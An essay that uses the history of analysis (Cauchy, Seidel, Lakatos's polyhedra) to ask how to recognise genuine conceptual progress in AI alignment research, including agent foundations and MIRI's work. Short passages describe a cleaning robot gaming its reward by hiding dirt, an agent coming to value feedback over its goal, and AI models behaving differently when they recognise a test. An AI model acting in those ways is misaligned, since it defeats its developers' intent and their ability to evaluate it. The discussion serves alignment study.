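Robinson's work also started a dispute among historians. If infinitesimals are coherent, Cauchy's sum theorem may not have been a mistake after all. Lakatos argued this in a 1966 lecture, and the mathematician Detlef Laugwitz argued it in the 1980s. Laugwitz held that Cauchy's famous errors are correct theorems when read with Cauchy's own concepts.

The argument rests on a theorem in Robinson's book. A series converges pointwise if, for every infinite n, the remainder after n terms is infinitesimal at every real x in the interval. It converges uniformly if this is also true at every hyperreal x in the interval. For the series (1 − x) + (1 − x)x + …, the remainder is xⁿ when 0 ≤ x < 1. If n is infinite, xⁿ is infinitesimal at every real x in this range, but it is about 0.37 at x = 1 − 1/n. Bascelli and colleagues propose that when Cauchy required in 1853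 that the sums of later terms "always" become infinitely small, he was extending the condition to such additional values of x. That would explain why he tested his own counterexample at x = 1/n.

Other historians see an error in the proof, which Grabiner traces to Cauchy's failure to distinguish pointwise from uniform convergence. Umberto Bottazzini thinks the infinitesimals themselves kept both Cauchy and Abel from finding the weak point in the proof. Enrico Giusti takes "always" to mean only that one n is large enough for every x. Craig Fraser objects that Laugwitz's reading reflects a theory of infinitesimals that Laugwitz helped develop in the 1950s. Bascelli and colleagues reply that they and Laugwitz compare Cauchy's steps with modern ones without attributing a modern number system to him.

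The tone has been bad on both sides. In *A Question of Fundamental Methodology* (Archibald, Arthur and colleagues 2022), nine historians answered this group's work, mainly on Leibniz. *Is Pluralism in the History of Mathematics Possible?*, by Bair, Borovik and colleagues, quotes the historians' complaint that their opponents "do not care much about rational discussion" and replies that the history of mathematics could benefit from several approaches.

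Cauchy's note of 1853, reprinted in *Œuvres complètes d'Augustin Cauchy* (1900), gives each side some support. The infinitely large n in his theorem fits the infinitesimal reading. But just before stating the theorem, he supposes that the sum of the terms from the nth to any later term can be made as small as we like by choosing n large enough, "for all values of x" between the given limits. This is uniform convergence in ordinary language, and it supports Giusti. It is also enough to complete the proof, whereas the infinitesimal reading needs a further result: the sum of the first n terms, which changes only infinitesimally when n is finite, must also do so for some infinite n. Bascelli and colleagues take this result from Robinson, who found a related principle in Cauchy's work of 1829.

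The word "always" is weak evidence for either side. Cauchy also describes his counterexample as "always convergent" for real values of x, although its remainder does not become small at x = 1/n. There the word cannot include infinitesimal inputs or mean uniform convergence. In a second theorem, on complex numbers, he requires that the sum always becomes infinitely small "for each of these values" of the variable, which sounds like pointwise convergence. When he sets x = 1/n, he calls n "a very large number", and his calculation works just as well if n is finite, although Katz describes this n as explicitly infinite.

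By 1853 Cauchy had a correct condition, and his use of infinitesimals had not kept him from finding it. His 1821 theorem is harder to defend. Its statement contains neither the word "always" nor the requirement that the same n work for all x. If Cauchy had meant convergence at infinitesimal inputs all along, he could have replied in 1853 that his counterexample did not satisfy the original hypothesis. Instead he conceded that, for series other than power series, the theorem could not be accepted "without restriction".

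## Six signs that a confusion was resolved rather than renamed

After Abel's example, mathematicians had several ways to keep Cauchy's sum theorem. They could deny that a sum with jumps is a proper function, restrict the theorem to power series, as Abel did, or look for the step in the proof that fails, as Seidel did. Each disposes of the counterexample, but only Seidel's search produced a concept that people could use elsewhere. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, developed a theory of such choices, which he presented as an argument about polyhedra (solids with flat faces) in an imaginary classroom.

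### How to meet a counterexample

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Euler noticed that V − E + F (corners minus edges plus faces) is also 2 for other polyhedra. The teacher in Lakatos's classroom gives a proof that goes back to Cauchy. We imagine the polyhedron as a hollow rubber skin, cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. We then draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so V − E + F stays the same. Next we remove triangles from the outside, in an order that also leaves it unchanged. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and adding back the face we cut out makes the total 2.

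A pupil then mentions a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it, for which the total is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

One response is to redefine "polyhedron" so that the hollow cube doesn't count, which Lakatos called monster-barring. *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations* (Bağçe and Başkent, 2009) follows the pupils who try this. Their new definitions still admit two tetrahedra joined along an edge, for which V − E + F is 3 rather than 2. A stricter definition admits a star-shaped solid that gives −6, and the next one admits a picture frame, which gives 0. The "Perfect Definition" excludes every counterexample by defining a polyhedron as a system of polygons with V − E + F = 2, but this empties the theorem of content by making it true by definition.

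Another pupil redescribes the monster. The star-shaped solid has 12 corners, 30 edges and 12 star-shaped faces, but if we count its surface as 60 triangles, it has 32 corners and 90 edges, and the total is 2. A more cautious pupil lists the exceptions, or retreats to a class of polyhedra that seems safe, much as Abel retreated to power series. But someone who lists exceptions cannot know whether the list is complete.

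Lakatos preferred to go back to the proof. It contained a hidden assumption that we can stretch any polyhedron flat after removing one face, which we can't do with the hollow cube. If we make this assumption a condition of the theorem, we exclude the hollow cube for a reason and define a new class of polyhedra. Lakatos called such a concept proof-generated. Werndl (2009), in *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics*, takes him to mean a definition that mathematicians need in order to prove a particular conjecture they value. Uniform convergence is one of Lakatos's examples.

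According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos admitted that his histories were "rationally reconstructed" and conceded in a footnote that a pupil's historical claim is false. His account of uniform convergence fits Seidel well but is less accurate for Weierstrass, who apparently never mentioned Cauchy's theorem.

### Repairs without a proof

Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had language models repair definitions that no theorem depended on. They chose ten nouns and ten verbs, and Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple definition of each. A friend, for example, was "a person you like who also likes you". One model described a case that the definition got wrong, another revised the definition, and the cycle repeated. The instructions forbade repairs that switched to a different concept, made the definition trivial or merely listed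 exceptions. In the larger experiment, three models from different companies took turns at random for 6,000 cycles, in 120 chains of 50. In the smaller one, Claude Opus 4.5 played against itself for 1,200 cycles. Opus also judged the results of both experiments.

Over the 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus's ratings of the definitions' accuracy rose modestly in the first two rounds and then levelled off, while the share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%. A fall in valid counterexamples therefore doesn't by itself show that definitions have become more accurate, because a definition can also survive when its critics run out of good objections.

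The longer definitions were no better, partly because many repairs answered objections that were wrong. One definition of "neighbor" required close proximity, and a model objected that a rural family's nearest neighbors may live two miles away. Opus and the human raters rejected the objection because two miles can be close in the country. When an objection was sound, the repairing model often just added exceptions, despite its instructions. Drucker and Mahowald suspect that the models may also mistake length for quality. Showing the models the whole history of a chain did not help.

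Five human raters accepted 32% of a sample of 60 counterexamples, while Opus accepted 60%, so the reported shares of valid counterexamples are probably too high. The models are also at least a year old, and newer ones may play better, but they would still have no proof to test a clause against. Seidel could check whether Cauchy's proof worked with a proposed condition, whereas players defining "friend" could only test a new clause against more cases, and nothing showed them which clauses were unnecessary.

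### The six signs

The history of analysis suggests six signs that a new concept has resolved a confusion:

1. Inferential work: proofs or predictions use the definition and fail without it.
2. Explained record: the new concept explains both why the old reasoning usually worked and where it failed.
3. Separated cases: one word is split into several, and examples show that the resulting properties really differ.
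4. Accepted odd cases: people keep the definition when it admits unwelcome examples, instead of patching it to exclude them.
5. Independent agreement: definitions reached by different routes turn out to be equivalent or to give the same verdicts.
6. Transfer: people who did not invent the concept can use it and reach the same correct answers.

Each of them has misled people at least once, or could have, and some appear decades later than others.

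### Evidence from proofs

Readers can see almost at once whether a concept does inferential work. Anyone who read Seidel's paper could delete his condition and see that the argument failed without it. Readers of the *Encyclopédie* could have noticed just as quickly that d'Alembert hardly used his definition of a limit. The condition matters here, not its name. We could rewrite every proof in analysis without the phrase "uniformly convergent", but many would fail without the requirement that a single N work for the whole interval. In strict logic a definition is only an abbreviation, although Coumans and Consoli (2023) point out in their interview study, *Definitions in practice*, that definitions also have other functions, since mathematicians often keep several equivalent ones.

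A definition can support many theorems and still be flawed. Lagrange's power series supported a whole book of theorems for about 25 years before Cauchy found the function exp(−1/x²), which does not equal its Taylor series around 0. Euler's formula follows from the "Perfect Definition" of a polyhedron and fails without it, but only because the definition includes the formula. So a definition should support conclusions that nobody wrote into it.

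Werndl objects that good definitions often don't come from proofs. She studied ten definitions of randomness in ergodic theory, which deals with the long-run behaviour of systems that change over time. Only one, a measure of how much information a system can produce per step, came from a proof. Mathematicians valued others because they captured a useful idea about nature, because they were equivalent to a condition people already cared about, or because they removed a redundant clause from an older definition. She finds the same variety in the theory of series, which includes uniform convergence. For instance, the formula for the range over which a power series converges is valued because it is equivalent to an earlier definition. A lack of inferential work is therefore a reason to ask what else a definition is for before rejecting it.

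A new concept can also explain the record of earlier work as soon as it appears. Cauchy's inequalities did this for the old habit of dropping h, and Seidel's paper did it for Cauchy's own proof.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher makes this relation to older work central. *Perception, Practice, and Ideal Agents* quotes him as saying that our mathematical beliefs are justified by their relation to earlier ones, and so on back to some rudimentary beginning. He also thinks that mathematicians pursue rigour when loose reasoning gets in the way of the problems they are working on, not out of a general wish for certainty. On this view, Euler could reasonably ignore Berkeley because he could check most of his answers, but mathematicians working with Fourier's series needed to know which operations to trust. They did not have to discard what they could not yet prove. In an interview excerpted in Daily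 Nous' *Rigor in Math* (2020), the philosopher John Burgess describes rigour as keeping such discoveries as conjectures, separate from theorems.

Kitcher called justified changes of this kind "rational interpractice transitions". *Mathematical Naturalism and the Powers of Symbolisms* objects that he ends up appealing to science to explain what "rational" means. The objection is fair against a general theory of mathematical knowledge, but it matters less here, because we don't need to define rationality before checking whether Seidel explained the old failures.

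Berkeley's theory of compensating errors is a cautionary example, because it explained the calculus's correct results only for curves whose tangents people already knew. Uniform convergence passes a harder test, because people can use it to prove that a new series of continuous functions has a continuous sum before they know what the sum is.

### Evidence from examples

Some distinctions become visible only when mathematicians enlarge their subject. Tappenden, in *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions*, uses prime numbers as an example. At school, a whole number above 1 is prime if only 1 and the number itself divide it. By another definition, a number is prime if, whenever it divides a product, it divides at least one of the factors. For ordinary whole numbers the two definitions agree. But suppose we also allow all numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers. Then

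6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5)

Apart from changes of sign, only 1 and 2 divide 2 in this system, so 2 meets the school definition of a prime. It fails the other definition because it divides 6, which equals (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), but divides neither of those factors, since half of either one is not in the system. In this part of number theory, mathematicians now call the school property "irreducible" and use "prime" only for the other property. The most significant facts about primes turn out to depend on that second property.

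Analysts sometimes waited a long time for such examples. Bolzano distinguished continuity from taking all intermediate values nearly six decades before Darboux published the standard example in his memoir.

People can also separate cases in the wrong place. Polyhedra with tunnels do differ from those without, but a tunnel alone does not make Euler's formula fail, even though the picture frame suggests it does. The Stanford entry describes a cube with a square hole drilled through it, whose front and back are ring-shaped faces. It has 16 corners, 24 edges and 10 faces, so V − E + F is 2. Drawing four lines across each ring, from the inner corners to the outer ones, adds 8 edges and 6 faces. This turns the cube into a picture frame and lowers the total to 0 without changing the tunnel.

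One sign is that a field accepts the odd cases its definition admits. The main evidence is that mathematicians kept a definition of continuity that admits Weierstrass's nowhere differentiable function. They could check immediately that the intermediate value theorem applies to it, but the application to Brownian motion came six decades later.

But people can also accept odd cases because they are attached to a bad definition. For decades, Euler and his contemporaries accepted 1/x as a continuous function and didn't revise their definition either. But their definition made the intermediate value theorem false, while the later one supported theorems about the strange functions it admitted.

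### Evidence from other people

Independent agreement can be quick to check if the definitions are exact. In 1872, anyone who understood both Dedekind's and Cantor's theories of the real numbers could prove that the two theories describe the same numbers.

Werndl gives an example from 1932, a property of ergodic systems called weak mixing. A system is ergodic if its possible states can't be split into two sizeable groups with no passage between them. Eberhard Hopf asked when a continuously moving system stays ergodic if observed only at regular intervals, whatever the interval. In another paper he asked when two copies of a system, run side by side, form an ergodic system. Bernard Koopman and John von Neumann started from a system's spectrum, which shows whether any part of its motion has a regular rhythm, and asked what it means if no part does. All three questions led to weak mixing, in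 which what happens now is nearly independent of what happened at almost any time in the distant past.

Yet Newton and Leibniz had also found the calculus by different routes and agreed on the answers, but their agreement didn't settle what an infinitely small quantity is. Agreement on results is weaker evidence than a proof that two definitions are equivalent. It is weaker still if both people drew on the same source, as Bolzano and Cauchy may have drawn on Lagrange.

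Transfer takes longer. Weierstrass's methods spread beyond Berlin mostly through his students and visitors. Gösta Mittag-Leffler came from Sweden and soon extended one of Weierstrass's theorems. Salvatore Pincherle attended in 1877–78 and published an account of the lectures in Italian in 1880. Rudio's mistaken note on uniform convergence seems to have been an isolated error.

Sofia Kovalevskaya provides stronger evidence, because she used the methods to correct her teacher. Berlin's university did not admit women, so Weierstrass taught her privately from 1870. He apparently expected that if a power series satisfies an equation of a certain broad type term by term, it also converges. In her dissertation of 1874 she showed that this fails for the equation that describes how heat spreads along a rod. If the temperature at position x is 1/(1 − x) at the start, then the series for the temperature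 at x = 0 after time t is

1 + 2t + 12t² + 120t³ + 1680t⁴ + …

Each coefficient is larger than the one before, first by a factor of 2, then 6, then 10, then 14, and so on. For any t other than 0, the terms therefore eventually grow without limit, and the series has no sum.

The Marquis de l'Hôpital published a textbook of Leibniz's methods in 1696, and several generations of readers used infinitely small quantities to reach the same correct answers. This showed that people could learn the method, but not that anyone knew where it would fail. The spread of a method is better evidence that a confusion was resolved when newcomers can also agree on which arguments are wrong, even if the inventor believed them.

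### What did not discriminate

Definitions that looked exact appeared both where a confusion was resolved and where it was only renamed. L'Huilier's definition of a limit looked more careful than Cauchy's, but it admitted values that keep moving away from their supposed limit. Checking proofs mechanically doesn't remove this problem. Paulson (2025) remarks in *The concept of definition* that a formal proof that all widgets are stable "isn't good for much" if there are no widgets, or if everything is stable.

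New notation is also a poor guide. L'Huilier's "lim" stood for a faulty concept, and Dirksen's better notation for series came almost two decades before the repair of Cauchy's theorem. But Tappenden describes how the Legendre symbol looked like a mere trick and turned out to be important. For an odd prime p, the symbol (n/p) is 0 if p divides n. Otherwise it is 1 if some square leaves the same remainder as n when divided by p, and −1 if none does. Squares not divisible by 7 leave a remainder of 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7, so (2/7) is 1 and (3/7) is −1.

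The Legendre symbol combines three cases in one expression. Dirichlet used it to reduce one of Gauss's proofs from eight cases to two, but a convenient abbreviation might have done as much. Much later, mathematicians found that the symbol is a special case of a function central to a far more general theory. That theory explains why two questions are so closely tied: whether p leaves the same remainder as a square when divided by q, and whether q leaves the same remainder as a square when divided by p. Tappenden concludes that the form of a definition does not show whether it is artificial. In his account, a definition is fruitful largely because its consequences help answer such "why" questions, and it can take more than a century to find out whether they do.

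Consensus among mathematicians was wrong both about what to accept and about what to reject. They went on using Cauchy's sum theorem for two decades after Abel gave an exception to it, and later most of them agreed that infinitesimals were incoherent. The historian Joseph Dauben quotes Lakatos's remark that Robinson's work had lifted infinitesimals from the status of "pre-scientific gibberish". Katz and Katz (2011), in *A Burgessian Critique of Nominalistic Tendencies in Contemporary Mathematics and its Historiography*, argue that the decision to rebuild analysis without infinitesimals also affected how people later taught the subject and wrote its history. If they are right, the standard history makes the concepts that prevailed look more inevitable than they were, and the signs should rest on proofs and examples that anyone can check.

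A feeling of clarity is the least reliable sign. A review of Kitcher's book in The New York Review of Books compares the moment of mathematical insight to a key turning in a lock, and adds that people get the same feeling from crosswords and thrillers. The feeling misled even Stokes, who thought his false claim about integrating series was evident.

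## What changes in a field without proofs or agreed results

The mathematicians who rebuilt analysis had known results to preserve. They would have rejected any new definition of a limit that did not give 2x as the derivative of x² and π²/6 as Euler's sum. Alignment researchers have no comparable set of results. A definition of "goal" should agree with a few judgments about clear cases, such as that a chess program tries to win and a falling stone does not try to reach the ground. Because there are so few of these judgments, explaining them is only weak evidence for a concept. They also offer the least guidance about unfamiliar AI systems, for which people most need the definition.

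Alignment researchers do prove theorems, but while a proof can show that a conclusion follows from a definition of an agent, it can't show that the definition fits the systems people build. Seidel didn't face this problem, because the series he studied were mathematical objects. They also stayed the same while he studied them. AI developers keep producing new systems with new abilities and failures, which Nguyen gives as one reason concepts in AI lag behind.

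Odd cases are also more dangerous in alignment. Mathematicians could keep Weierstrass's nowhere differentiable function because their theorems remained true of it. But if developers reward a cleaning robot for leaving no visible dirt, it may learn to push the dirt under a rug. The developers can't treat this as a harmless curiosity, because training favours whatever satisfies their definition of clean most easily. When a definition serves as a target, accepting its odd cases may be a mistake rather than a good sign.

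### The hindsight objection

People study the rigorization of analysis because it succeeded, but signs that appear in successes may also be common in failures. Suppose researchers propose 100 concepts and 10 succeed. If all 10 successes and 30 of the failures show a certain sign, a concept with that sign has only a 25% chance of success, but someone who studied only the successes couldn't know this.

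Catastrophe theory is a more worrying comparison than the failures in the history of analysis, such as Lagrange's power series and L'Huilier's limits, because analysis succeeded as a field. The French mathematician René Thom developed the theory in the 1960s to classify the ways a smoothly changing system can suddenly jump to a new state. The classification was sound and other mathematicians learned to use it. In the 1970s Christopher Zeeman applied it to attacking dogs, prison riots and stock market crashes, but the soundness of the mathematics was no evidence that it applied to them. Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann argued in *Nature* in 1977 that such applications rested on poor assumptions and achieved little.

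*Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) defends studying agents mathematically, without experiments. An anonymous critic objected in the comments that people remember the pure mathematics that later proved useful and forget the far larger amount that did not. Another commenter, aysja, answered that most experiments also lead nowhere, and that a few successes as valuable as information theory can justify many failures. That is a good argument for funding such research, but it doesn't help anyone recognize which results are successes.

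### Measuring temperature before understanding it

Concepts can also improve without proofs. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how people learned to measure temperature long before they had a settled theory of heat.

Thermometer makers marked the level of a liquid in freezing and in boiling water and divided the distance into 100 equal parts. This assumes that the liquid expands evenly. But when a mercury thermometer reads 50, one filled with alcohol reads about 44 and one filled with water about 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly, we would have to compare each liquid's volume with the true temperature, which would already require a reliable thermometer.

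In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault got around this problem by asking only whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely, even when Regnault filled them with air at different densities. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used thermodynamics to define temperature without reference to any particular substance, and the air thermometer turned out to need only small corrections. Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. People use an imperfect standard to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the original.

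Alignment researchers could use Regnault's test without agreeing on a theory. If two versions of a test for some trait differ only in wording that shouldn't matter, but give different results for the same AI model, at least one of them is faulty. Agreement would prove less, because a set of identical water thermometers would all give the same wrong reading of 26. Alignment researchers also have nothing as reliable as boiling water to calibrate their tests against, and an AI model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

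AI developers have made great progress by measuring systems before understanding them. This works because the score that measures a system's performance can also serve as its training target. Nguyen calls this kind of reliable performance operational rigor and thinks it explains why AI has advanced so far ahead of clear concepts. But he argues that understanding has to come first in alignment, because developers also have to know what a powerful system will not do, even in situations unlike any they have tested. To know that, they must understand its objectives well enough to anticipate failures.

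### Concepts under pressure

In *Why Agent Foundations?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth defends conceptual work on questions such as what it means for a part of the world to optimize. He thinks most alignment proposals fail because of Goodhart's law, which is that a measure tends to stop being good when people or machines aim at it. He therefore looks for "true names", mathematical formulations that remain good measures however hard something optimizes for them.

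The difference between correlation and mutual information illustrates the idea. Suppose a machine's state x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and we want a display to reveal nothing about it. If we require only zero correlation between the two, a display that shows x² passes, because x and x³ both average zero. Yet anyone who sees a 0 on the display knows that x is 0. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Here it is about 0.92 bits, and it would be zero only if the display revealed nothing about x. Both definitions of "revealing nothing" are exact, but an optimizer can satisfy the one based on correlation and still leak information about x.

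Abram Demski, a researcher who worked at MIRI, replies in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* that the search for true names "sounds like magic" and leaves out useful ideas. His counterexample is the quantilizer, a rule for choosing actions that limits how hard a system optimizes. In one version, we take the actions that a careful human might choose, rank them by score and pick one at random from the top 1%. The quantilizer is then at most 100 times as likely as the human to take any given action. If the human would cause a catastrophe one time in a million, the quantilizer causes one at most one time in ten thousand, and we can prove this without defining "catastrophe". The guarantee breaks down under strong optimization, but we can calculate how fast. If we pick from the top 0.01% instead, for example, the bound rises to one in a hundred.

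Demski suggests finding out which concepts we need by trying to write a complete argument for safety. A "Builder" proposes a plan and states its assumptions, and a "Breaker" looks for cases in which the assumptions hold but the plan fails. If words like "optimization" or "values" keep obstructing the argument, those are the words to define. He adapted the method from a report on how to get AI systems to reveal what they know. The method resembles the exchanges in Lakatos's classroom, except that the Breaker's counterexample is usually a story about a system nobody has built, rather than an existing object like the hollow cube.

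Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected to how such stories direct research. Suppose we reward an agent for approaching a diamond. The Breaker points out that the agent might come to care about the feedback instead of the diamond, since both motives fit the rewards it receives. Turner accepts that this could happen, but he thinks the useful question is which training conditions make it happen, and that experiments could narrow down the answer. If researchers treat the possibility as a refutation, they abandon a simple approach for ever more contorted ones.

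Demski answered that the Builder is free to make exactly Turner's argument, so any bias comes from how people play the game. This is right about the rules, but in practice the freedom helps only if players go back and test plans they have rejected. Drucker and Mahowald's language models also had rules against bad repairs and often broke them.

Adam Shimi, who lists switching between meanings of a word as a symptom of confusion, also warns against moving to mathematics too soon. He admits that he once wrote a formal definition of goal-directedness and studied its properties without carefully checking whether it fitted the idea, a mistake Wentworth pointed out. Shimi also thinks people with his training in theoretical computer science tend to judge a definition by its elegance, generality or mathematical depth, although most of the field's best formal work needs only basic mathematics. By contrast,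 he advises philosophers and social scientists to build more mathematical models.

Wentworth's safeguard is to try a definition on at least three applications that differ as much as possible. These applications can partly replace the trusted results that were available in analysis, because a definition tailored to one application will probably fail on another.

### Is there a simple theory of agents?

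Agency may have no exact definition worth finding. In 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, criticized what he called "realism about rationality", the assumption that rationality and intelligence have a simple underlying theory. A defender of the assumption compared it to early astronomy. The people who thought planets moved in circles were wrong, but those who eventually found the right laws had inherited their search for a simple rule. Ngo replied that planets are unusually simple, and that sociologists who study happiness or investors who study start-ups learn more from trial and error than from elegant equations.

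Ngo has since written, in a comment on *Agent foundations*, that he now endorses something very close to the view he had criticized, and that we should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. When another reader asked him to explain the change, he linked to "the closest thing I have". He may have good reasons, but his comment cites nothing comparable to Abel's series that would let anyone check whether he was right to change his mind.

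Altair is also confident that there is a theory to find. He spends his time reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems, and finds it hard to see how experiments would help. The powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet and would be too dangerous to experiment on, and he thinks current models don't show the phenomenon he is studying. He takes the theory of computation as his precedent. In 1936, Alan Turing described what any mechanical procedure can compute, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer.

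Commenters pointed out that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics, not to help build better computers as Altair had supposed. But the example supports Altair's case in another way, because Turing showed that his definition of what is computable was equivalent to a very different one that Alonzo Church had just proposed. Agent foundations would look much more like the theory of computation if rival definitions of an agent also turned out to be equivalent.

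The anonymous critic suspects that computation is a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat formal version. The critic adds that humans and current AI models are at least partly agents and can be studied now, and sees little reason to expect a theory that doesn't explain either to be right about the first powerful AI. Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared agent foundations to string theory, a branch of physics that critics say nobody can test.

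Altair answered that he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, but after a little over three years of work he doesn't have one to test. Cole Wyeth, a researcher in the field, reported a small success. He had predicted that language models would do reasonably well, without extra training, at an idealized prediction task in which short computer programs generate most of the data. They apparently do, though he calls the link to theory very loose.

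It seems fair to let Altair look for definitions before he tests them. But the history of analysis doesn't support going without tests for long. Euler could check his sum by adding up a thousand terms, and analysts used such calculations much as scientists use experiments.

Kaarel Hänni doubts that the study of thinking will ever end in a finished theory. In *confusion isn’t going away*, he argues that people become less confused about particular questions, but their interests grow with their understanding. He compares what we understand to a ball in a space with very many dimensions, where most of the volume lies near the surface. In three dimensions, the outermost 1% of the radius contains only about 3% of the ball's volume, but in a thousand dimensions it contains more than 99.99%. However large the ball becomes, most of what we know borders on something we don't. The same thing happened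 in analysis, where the definition of continuity led people to ask what a real number is, and Cantor's work on such questions led to new puzzles about infinite sets. The sign of progress is therefore that a particular question has become answerable, not that the field feels less confused.

### The reviews of 2016

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, made an unusually thorough attempt to judge conceptual work from outside. MIRI submitted five papers and results from the previous 18 months. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed the papers, and one staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The funder compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. It recommended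 a grant of $500,000 and decided against a larger one of $1.5 million a year for two years.

The reviewers were able to check the mathematics. One found several gaps in the main proof of a paper about predictions whose outcomes become known only after long delays, but suspected the authors could repair it. Soares (2016) admitted in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that the proof was "a bit lax", and one of the authors published clarifications.

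It was much harder to settle whether the theorems mattered. One paper dealt with software that must prove a new version of itself safe before installing it. Gödel showed that a consistent logical system of the relevant kind cannot prove its own consistency, so the paper used a tower of systems, each of which can prove the one below it consistent. According to Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside expert estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. But both of the funder's own reviewers doubted that practical AI systems would face the problem, since such systems probably won't reason by proving theorems.

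Soares replied that such systems will rely on rough methods, but that a rough version of something that can't work probably won't work either. He thought the choice of problems depended on mathematical intuitions that are very hard to pass on, and hoped people could judge these intuitions better once MIRI had a track record.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its senior researcher, had explained beforehand that the most useful ideas would have simple cores and would seem obvious to a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem. Uniform convergence supports his point, since it differs from pointwise convergence only in the position of one phrase, but Seidel's readers could see at once how the change affected Cauchy's proof. If MIRI was right about the reviewers, their verdict tells us little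 about its progress, and MIRI had lost one of its few ways of discovering its mistakes.

The choice of papers may also have counted against MIRI. In the forum discussion *Is the logical induction result going to be published/presented at a conference?*, a MIRI staff member noted that Open Philanthropy had left out the only submitted paper that MIRI had written with academic publication in mind.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy increased its support to $3.75 million over three years. The main new evidence about the research was a very positive review of logical induction by one outstanding machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical after weighing its advisers' views. One reviewer could make so much difference because so few people were qualified to judge the work. In the earlier review, Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, had tended to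 be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem more deeply, but people who spend years on a problem may also come to share its assumptions.

### MIRI's forecast and its outcome

Logical induction grew out of an unexpected connection between two methods of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, described in two of the papers that Open Philanthropy reviewed. One method respected logical relations, so that claims known to exclude each other received probabilities adding up to at most 1. The other learned from patterns, so that a distant digit of π was as likely to be 3 as 5. The simple versions of these methods were incompatible, and Soares reports that attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction, a more general theory.

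In 2018 Nate Soares cited similar experiences as reasons for optimism about a new programme. One of its aims was to find new foundations for optimization that would be easier to understand than gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments that trains neural networks. He wrote that the work kept opening exciting lines of inquiry and that useful connections had appeared between strands that had at first seemed unrelated. He had also stumbled on a solution to an older MIRI problem while working on the programme. "None of us expect this research to die soon", he wrote. MIRI kept most of its results private, so outsiders could not check whether the new lines of inquiry led anywhere.

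Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to make it their main work. A year earlier, MIRI had still felt it was making steady progress, although it was disappointed with the concrete results. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) also reported less concrete progress than expected and announced that MIRI was scaling back the work.

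This doesn't prove the ideas were wrong. Soares gave them up partly because he thought powerful AI might arrive before such slow work paid off, and some of his colleagues still hoped to rescue them. This is also only one research programme. But MIRI's researchers had found surprising connections both before logical induction and before this failure, so finding such connections did little to distinguish that result from this failure.

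Soares was unsure whether the fault lay in MIRI's execution, in the difficulty of the subject or in the theory itself. When Cauchy's theorem failed, Seidel could look for the faulty step in a published proof. Outsiders had nothing comparable to examine in MIRI's work, and even the people who did it did not know what kind of mistake to look for.

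## Optimization: competing definitions and the cases that break them

MIRI kept most of its work on new foundations for optimization private, but Yudkowsky and several others have published definitions of the word that anyone can test on examples. In mathematics, optimizing a function means finding the input that makes its value as large or as small as possible. Alignment researchers use the word more broadly, for processes such as natural selection, a chess program or a team of builders, which all push some part of the world towards outcomes that would almost never happen by chance. The researchers want to know what these processes have in common and how to tell whether a trained AI system contains one.

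### Optimization in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, wanted to measure how well a mind gets what it wants. His formula needs a preference ranking of the possible outcomes and a baseline, which gives the probability of each outcome when nothing is optimizing. If p is the baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved, then

optimization power = log₂(1/p) bits

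Suppose a room has ten light switches, with 1,024 equally likely settings. Anna wants the first eight switches on and doesn't care about the other two, so four settings suit her perfectly. If she gets one of them, p is 4/1,024, or 1/256, and her optimization power is 8 bits.

Ben cares only about the first switch. Half of all settings suit him, so the same result is worth 1 bit by his ranking. The number of bits also depends on the baseline. If springs keep each switch on 90% of the time, the first eight are all on 43% of the time without Anna's help, and her result is worth about 1.2 bits instead of 8.

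Anything can look optimized if we choose the ranking afterwards. If we flip a coin 30 times and then declare the resulting sequence the preferred one, the coin appears to have achieved 30 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky answers that attributing preferences must make our description of events shorter. Here it doesn't, because stating the preferred sequence takes 30 bits too. He also requires that there be no simpler description that leaves preferences out. If a coin always lands heads, we can just say so without attributing a preference to it. But this makes optimization depend partly on the observer. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind might predict a human brain as we predict the moving parts of a machine, and have no need to describe it as optimizing.

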